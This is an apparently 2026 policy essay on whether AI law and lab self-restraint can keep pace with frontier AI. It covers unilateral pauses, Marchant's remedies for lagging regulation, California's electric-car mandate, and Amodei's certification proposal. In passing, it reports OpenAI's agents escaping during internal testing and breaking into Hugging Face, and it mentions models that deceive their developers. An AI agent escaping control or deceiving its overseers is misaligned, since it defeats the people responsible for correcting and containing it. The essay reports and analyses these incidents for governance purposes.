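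Some critics think a company in Anthropic's position should stop on its own, without waiting for rivals, a law or China, a position they call SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's first essay was like slowing down to 50. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

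A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with a hypothetical example. If AI development has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds AI quickly and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, then leaving the race to others makes a good outcome less likely. This is Tan's "saviour premium" again, and it holds only if Anthropic is the safer developer.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause after which a company can rejoin the race, whereas both sides of this dispute assume that stopping means leaving it. The company would stop capability research, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products. If no other company followed, it would resume training.

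A temporary pause is worth trying on much weaker evidence that rivals will follow than a pause the lab cannot reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab gains 20 from a joint pause and loses 5 from a temporary pause nobody joins. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance *p* that others will follow satisfies 20*p* > 5(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 20 percent. If the lab could not resume and stood to lose 50, *p* would have to be above 71 percent.

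Irving warns that a conditional pause may in some respects be harder for companies to agree to than a simple one, because they would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether others were following. For example, Anthropic could take OpenAI's response in November as either a first step towards joint limits or a refusal to slow down now.

Amodei places more hope in what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread without an agreement. He asks new employees who joined because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Each company would then gain more from being cautious, which could help even in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic also has a selfish reason to be cautious, since the same practices help it recruit.

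In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the recruiting effect is real and usually good. But he objects that Anthropic also races for the lead, which makes others race harder, and that even its own safety standards are woefully inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can influence others to some extent without leading. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could keep much of the benefit of its example while speeding up its rivals less.

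Other critics think slowing down would do harm. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on an "AI winter". Restarting would then be difficult, and progress would depend mainly on chips gradually improving. The essay treats never building superintelligence as worse than even a moderate risk to human existence.

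Investors might well leave if governments banned frontier training for years, but they showed no sign of leaving when Anthropic announced a six-week pause. The objection that investors would leave is therefore much stronger against Lifland's many years of slowdown than against a 60-day wait, during which companies could still train models, sell them and do research with older ones. Even against the longer slowdown, the objection holds only if investors would not come back once developers could show that the technology was safer.

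## Can law and standards be made to keep up?

If developers can slow down by only a few months, governments may have to close the gap by making law adapt faster. Marchant's 2011 chapter ended with nine ways to do this, which fall into four groups.

| How it works | Marchant's remedies | Cause of the gap it mainly treats |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide sooner | Direct final rules, statutes on single issues, specialist courts, independent bodies | Slow procedure |
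| Officials have to look again | Sunset clauses, periodic reviews, adaptive management | Missing knowledge and neglect |
| Rules need less revision | General principles instead of detailed rules | Slow procedure |
| Companies regulate themselves, sometimes under an agency's supervision | Self-regulation and "cooperative" regulation | Slow procedure |

The last column does not include competitive pressure. Marchant was writing about legislatures, agencies and courts, and nothing on his list directly changes what a company gains by getting ahead of a more careful rival.

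### Faster rules

A direct final rule skips the proposal stage of notice and comment. The agency publishes the final text with an effective date, and the rule takes effect then unless somebody sends a significant objection, in which case the agency withdraws it and returns to the usual procedure. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Procedures for Noncontroversial and Expedited Rulemaking* (1995) recommended this method for rules that agencies expect nobody to oppose. An objection is significant if it explains why the rule would be inappropriate or why it would not work without a change, so one well-argued letter can force a withdrawal.

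Recent results fit that design. The federal energy regulator published a direct final rule in October 2025, and nearly all of it took effect 45 days later, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The Department of Energy issued a similar direct final rule in May 2026 but withdrew it after receiving objections, four days before it was due to take effect. A year earlier, the department had tried to rescind civil rights rules the same way. It had to delay four direct final rules after receiving tens of thousands of negative comments, as E&E News' *DOE punts civil rights rules after public outcry* reported, and later withdrew at least one.

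Direct final rules could help an agency with routine updates, such as changing the format of an incident report. They would do little for contested rules on frontier AI, because any developer could stop one by objecting in writing. In an emergency, an agency can issue an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it, but the agency must be able to persuade a court that it had good cause. Neither method would have helped with the ozone table or the Delaney Clause, which only Congress could change.

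Congress can also give a decision to an independent body. Marchant's examples include the commission that chose which American military bases to close, which at least one study credited with resisting political pressure. That commission had an advantage because members of Congress could agree that some bases should close, even though each wanted to protect the ones in their own state or district. They disagree about whether to have binding limits on AI at all, and they would have to settle that before a commission could work out the details.

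### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so opponents of change can't preserve the existing law just by blocking a vote. This works only if the law actually lapses. Congress could ignore the renewal dates in its environmental statutes because the statutes stayed in force anyway.

Sunset clauses became popular in American states in the 1970s, but later studies have not found that they reduced waste. Legislators often renewed agencies out of the same inertia the clauses were supposed to overcome. But Jacob Gersen, a legal scholar who studied laws passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, thinks temporary legislation should be the normal choice in certain well-specified areas, though he warns that it has a potential "political dark side".

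A sunset clause favors whoever wants no rule when there is a deadlock. The Energy Department's withdrawn rule of 2026 would have made 21 parts of the department's regulations expire after a year unless officials extended or replaced them. One commenter objected that the regulations would lapse even if the department never held the public consultations it had promised. Similarly, if Congress passed an AI safety law with a four-year limit and then deadlocked again, the law would expire even if it was working well.

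### Rules that learn

Under adaptive management, an idea from ecology, officials treat a rule as provisional, collect evidence on how it is working, and adjust it. A sunset clause, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to learn anything before the vote. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that had both promised to reconsider a rule and systematically gathered new evidence to inform that decision. Of 32 reported initiatives, only five qualified. Six others had promised a review every two, three or five years, but McCray and his colleagues could not confirm that any of these reviews had happened. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency produced a series of studies, but its staff could not remember anyone using them to change a rule.

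The best of the five was the EPA's programme for air quality limits. EPA staff summarize the research on a pollutant, and an outside scientific committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. Congress also paid for extra research on fine particles, followed by a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. Over time the agency moved from limiting all airborne particles to limiting the smallest ones, which do the most harm. It often missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after being sued.

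This programme, working much as Congress had intended, produced the new ozone limit and so made the table in the statute obsolete. Making one part of a law adaptive can therefore create a mismatch if the parts that depend on it stay fixed.

*Dynamic Rulemaking* (2016) examined 462 revisions to 183 rules at three federal agencies and found that agencies have various incentives to revise their rules, apart from any formal duty to review them. This suggests that such duties may matter less than their supporters think. The finding is encouraging for rules an agency can change by itself, but not for statutes.

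### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required that 2 percent of the cars and lightest trucks the seven largest carmakers produced for the state be emission-free from model year 1998, rising to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. Batteries were still poor, and the board hoped to force the industry to improve them. It also scheduled a progress review every two years. The board's *Updated Informative Digest* records the outcome.

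| Year | Main changes to the mandate |
|---|---|
| 1996 | No quota until 2003, but carmakers agree to supply more than 1,800 electric cars with advanced batteries |
| 1998 | Cars with extremely low emissions can fill part of the 10 percent, leaving at least 4 percent for true zero-emission cars |
| 2001 | Hybrids and similar cars can fill half of that 4 percent, while the total quota will rise to 16 percent by 2018 |
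| 2003 | The start moves to 2005, and carmakers can choose a new path that requires about 250 fuel-cell cars from the whole industry by 2008 |

The 1996 change shows how a review can supply missing knowledge. Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, describe how a panel of battery experts told the board in 1995 that existing batteries would not give drivers the range they wanted, and that better types were about 15 years away. Zero-emission cars were only beginning to reach the California market about 15 years later. If the board had been unable to revise its quota, it would have spent those years requiring companies to sell cars that few people would buy.

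The mandate may still have sped up invention. American patents on electric vehicles had been falling by about one a year before 1991, but grew by about 20 a year from 1992 to 1998. Research programmes in Japan and France probably contributed too. Bedsworth and Taylor concluded in *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program* (2007) that the programme had put thousands of extremely clean cars on the road, though by very different means than its creators intended.

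This flexibility made the rules unstable. The Public Policy Institute of California said that the major changes had left businesses uncertain about demand, which may have slowed innovation. A carmaker that invested heavily to meet the 1998 quota lost some of its advantage when the board dropped the quota. The changes also gave opponents new legal grounds. The board came close to regulating fuel economy, a federal matter, when it rewarded hybrids in 2001, and a federal judge temporarily blocked that year's amendments in 2002 for that reason.

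A review clause also cannot protect a rule from a more powerful government. The board later adopted zero-emission standards for model years 2026 to 2035, but California needs a federal waiver to set its own car standards, and UC Davis (2025) lists the revocation of that waiver among recent setbacks.

If AI regulators promised to relax any safety requirement that proved impossible, they would create a similar temptation. Every lab would gain if none of them met the requirement, and a lab that met it would undermine the others' claim that it was impossible. Reviewers would therefore need evidence from people who don't work for the companies, as the California board got from its battery panel.

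### Principles instead of details

Legislators can also write rules that need less revision. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority let firms design their own risk-management systems as long as they met 11 high-level principles (Alexander, 2009, *Principles v. Rules in Financial Regulation*). The regulator stated the results it wanted and supervisors judged whether each firm had achieved them, so the principles didn't need rewriting whenever a bank invented a new product.

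Black (2010) writes in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* that the crisis severely damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, but that detailed rules did not do much better. Hector Sants, the authority's chief executive, announced a change of philosophy in a speech reported by Investment Executive, only two months after a Canadian panel had recommended the British model.

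Principles need rewriting less often but require more supervision, because supervisors must understand each firm well enough to tell whether its methods work. That would be hard for a team as small as the EU's frontier-model unit. Principles also rely on the company to fill in what supervisors don't know. The company knows most about its own models, but it may have reasons to interpret a vague duty in its own favor, especially if its rivals do.

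### The case for soft law

Marchant came to rely more on soft law. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalled people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no statute specific to it. Soft law can cross borders, and people can try out a code and drop it if it fails. Governments had set up more of the soft-law programmes for AI he studied than any other kind of organization had.

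He and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 such programmes and assessed each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to make sure anyone delivered what the programme promised. The White House accord would probably fall into this group, since its auditors report to each company's own board. The remaining third, about 210 programmes, had such a mechanism, but that doesn't prove it worked.

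Marchant found that soft law works better when people regard it as legitimate and something indirectly enforces it. His best example is stem cell research, where leading journals enforce agreed standards, without any law, by refusing to publish scientists who ignore them. Journals have much less influence over frontier developers, which keep many of their most important findings secret. Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that ignores a code of conduct, and courts could treat an established code as the standard of care. Both measures are more useful against ordinary harms than against a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

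Companies also follow codes because they fear that governments will otherwise impose something stricter. Marchant gives this as a reason to expect guidelines for self-driving cars to work. But the threat is weak if companies know the legislature is deadlocked, so soft law partly depends on the binding law it is supposed to replace.

The main objection to soft law is that voluntary rules fail when breaking them is profitable. Marchant accepts much of this. He writes that guidelines work best when every company has its own reasons to follow them, such as making products compatible, and that companies are harder to persuade when following the guidelines will hurt their profits. In the two-lab example, a code with good inspections could be enough in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma only a penalty will stop a lab from going Fast.

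A company's own rules sometimes restrain it. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted its new safety controls partly because its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's safety framework. The Hugging Face incident was the other reason, so it is hard to tell how much the framework would have achieved alone.

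### How AI rules try to stay current

Recent AI laws combine several of these tools. The EU's AI Act states its duties for general-purpose models in fairly broad terms, and a code of practice explains how to fulfil them. Officials and companies can revise the code without going back to the European Parliament. A company that doesn't sign the code, or later leaves it, must still obey the Act. This avoids the main weakness of soft law, which is that companies can escape a duty by leaving.

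Computing thresholds also need updating. The European Commission can update its threshold by itself, but California's agencies cannot. In its proposals for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) asks that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a test of what a model can do may eventually have to replace the computing threshold. At its recent pace, the time horizon would grow about tenfold between annual reviews. Anthropic also wants developers to publish risk reports every six months, and more often if progress accelerates.

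Another tool is a legal duty for developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which is part of California's SB 53. Anthropic's version would require developers to publish a framework, follow it, and certify each year that they had done so, with fines for material misrepresentation. Developers could then improve their tests without waiting for a legislature, which helps with both slow procedure and missing knowledge, but less with competitive pressure. A developer could no longer quietly abandon a promise when a rival catches up, but it could still openly weaken the promise or make a vague one to begin with.

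Amodei proposes that medical regulators decide now what evidence would justify a later change, a tool that is not on Marchant's list. Drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He wants regulators to specify how accurate an AI simulation must be before it can replace, say, an animal test, so that they can accept it as soon as it is good enough. Legislators could do the same for dangerous capabilities by naming the safeguards a model will need once it passes a given test. A relative scale would have kept the ozone table current in a similar way.

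Lawmakers have so far mostly adopted rules that companies could easily accept. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Such laws can stop companies from backsliding, but they can do little to close a gap that existing practice has left open.

### Amodei's aviation model

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends a two-stage answer to the Collingridge dilemma. He thought that while the risks were unclear, governments should only require developers to disclose their tests and incidents. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how seriously AI could threaten cybersecurity.

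He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei himself gives a strong reason for caution about detailed rules. If a company writes a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, he says, 95 percent of the work may well go to items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest dangers are left off it. Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary policy, which is much easier to amend than a statute.

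Anthropic's proposals may contain an example. Under them, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A month after the proposals, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone. The loss-of-control clause would not have covered that incident, though another part of the definition, on models that deceive their developers, might have. Under a House bill introduced on 23 July, any loss of control of a frontier model would count, even if no one is hurt.

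A power to block releases addresses competitive pressure more directly than anything on Marchant's list, because it also applies to a developer's American rivals. A careful lab would have less to fear from a careless one whose model was blocked from sale. But a ban on release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which escaped during internal testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a rival proposal from OpenAI, published eight days before Anthropic's, would not let the evaluator block a model, and finds that most of the institutions OpenAI's plan relies on do not exist yet. Anthropic admits that there is no mature system of independent evaluators either.

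Somebody also has to hold the regulator to account, as the abrupt export order of June 2026 showed. Anthropic's options include requiring the agency to sue a developer instead of punishing it directly, and letting the agency act only on specific violations, not on its own view of the risk. Under the second option, a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with nothing to act on. Anthropic recognizes the danger of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Such safeguards would also slow the agency down.

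David Sacks objects that Anthropic is using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. He says an AI agency would leave models in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. According to Fortune, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar accusation when Anthropic warned of an AI-powered cyberattack, telling a senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture".

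Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the largest companies and spare smaller ones. Its proposals cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. That protects start-ups, but not a medium-sized challenger. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, but 0.03 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August.

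That advantage is real, but it supports scaling the duties to a company's size more than having none. Kahn points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The queues are a better objection, because a few weeks' wait hurts a developer more when rivals abroad don't have to wait, and an agency with too few testers would cause delays unrelated to safety.

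### Continuous oversight

Even a yearly review may be too slow for systems that change after release. In *Agile AI governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum's 2026 annual meeting, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga want governments and companies to replace periodic audits with constant monitoring. Software would check for harmful behaviour in real time, and safeguards would adjust to the results. They cite Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, which tests systems for accuracy, bias and other qualities, as evidence that a country can run standard tests nationwide.

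Another of their examples is a monitoring product from Cognizant, where Banifatemi is chief responsible AI officer. The idea may still be right, but the example points to a different form of capture from the one Sacks describes. If regulators depend on commercial monitoring, the companies that sell it will influence what counts as safe, and those companies may have AI developers as customers.

Monitoring mainly addresses a lack of knowledge. Someone still has to turn it on, which OpenAI failed to do in July, and must have the authority and the will to act on its alerts.

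Safeguards that adjust themselves would not have to wait for human action, but they would also remove the stage at which people can object. Under notice and comment, people can read a proposed rule, argue against it and challenge it in court. If a threshold moves overnight because a program detected a new pattern, a user who loses access may not know which rule applied or whom to ask. Officials could keep some of this speed by letting software impose a temporary restriction that lapses after a few days unless a named person confirms it and gives reasons.
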